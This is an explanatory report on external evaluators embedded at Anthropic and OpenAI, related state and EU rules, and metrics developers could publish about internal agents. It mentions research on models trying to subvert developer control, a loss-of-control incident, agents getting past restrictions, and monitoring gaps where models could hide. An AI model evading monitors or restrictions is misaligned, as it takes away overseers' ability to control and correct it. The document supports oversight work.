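CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information, and some details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

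These terms largely fulfil Amodei's promise and are much closer to the GovAI-led proposal than any earlier terms, but so far only METR has this level of access. Other evaluators work under narrower arrangements, and some, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish. Six people will also have to choose carefully what to examine in a company that had 30,000 agents working on one platform in August.

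On November 16, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will study whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review some of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

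This does not yet amount to employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says so about its own six-week pilot, starting in early December. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx's and OpenAI's comments come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

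Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He is right based on the published terms, although OpenAI calls the programme a first phase and plans a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Most of the agents in July's hacking test ran on such a model, so the public would have learned nothing about that model from an assessment on these terms. Transluce will, however, give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused.

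### What the law requires

Three legal texts touch on the subject, and Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant passages.

California's SB 53 deals most directly with internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well safeguards work. They must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with these requirements.

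The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models. It calls for appropriate access but leaves unclear what that means in practice, so a company could presumably argue that an API is enough.

None of the quoted passages mentions how many agents a developer runs. Under these passages, a company could go from 1,000 internal agents to a million without having to report the increase, unless it chose to cover that increase in its own risk assessment.

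Courts may obtain more information, but usually after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Figures a developer could publish

A developer doesn't have to wait for a law to publish figures about its agents. It would have to leave out some details, because a precise map of the gaps in its monitoring would help attackers and could teach its own models where to hide. Totals for broad kinds of work would give away much less, and embedded evaluators could check them against the company's records. Each quarter, a developer could publish:

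- the average and highest number of agents running at once, including subagents, and the largest number it has managed to stop in a drill
- the share of its computing power that it can trace to a registered agent and a responsible person
- the share of agent activity that monitors cover, with separate figures for training, testing and other internal use
- the share of planted harmful transcripts that reached a human reviewer, and how many it planted
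- the median and longest times from a harmful act to a flag, and from a flag to a person's decision
- the time from a stop order to the last sign of activity in its latest drill
- the number of times agents got past a restriction, and how many of those cases its own monitors found first
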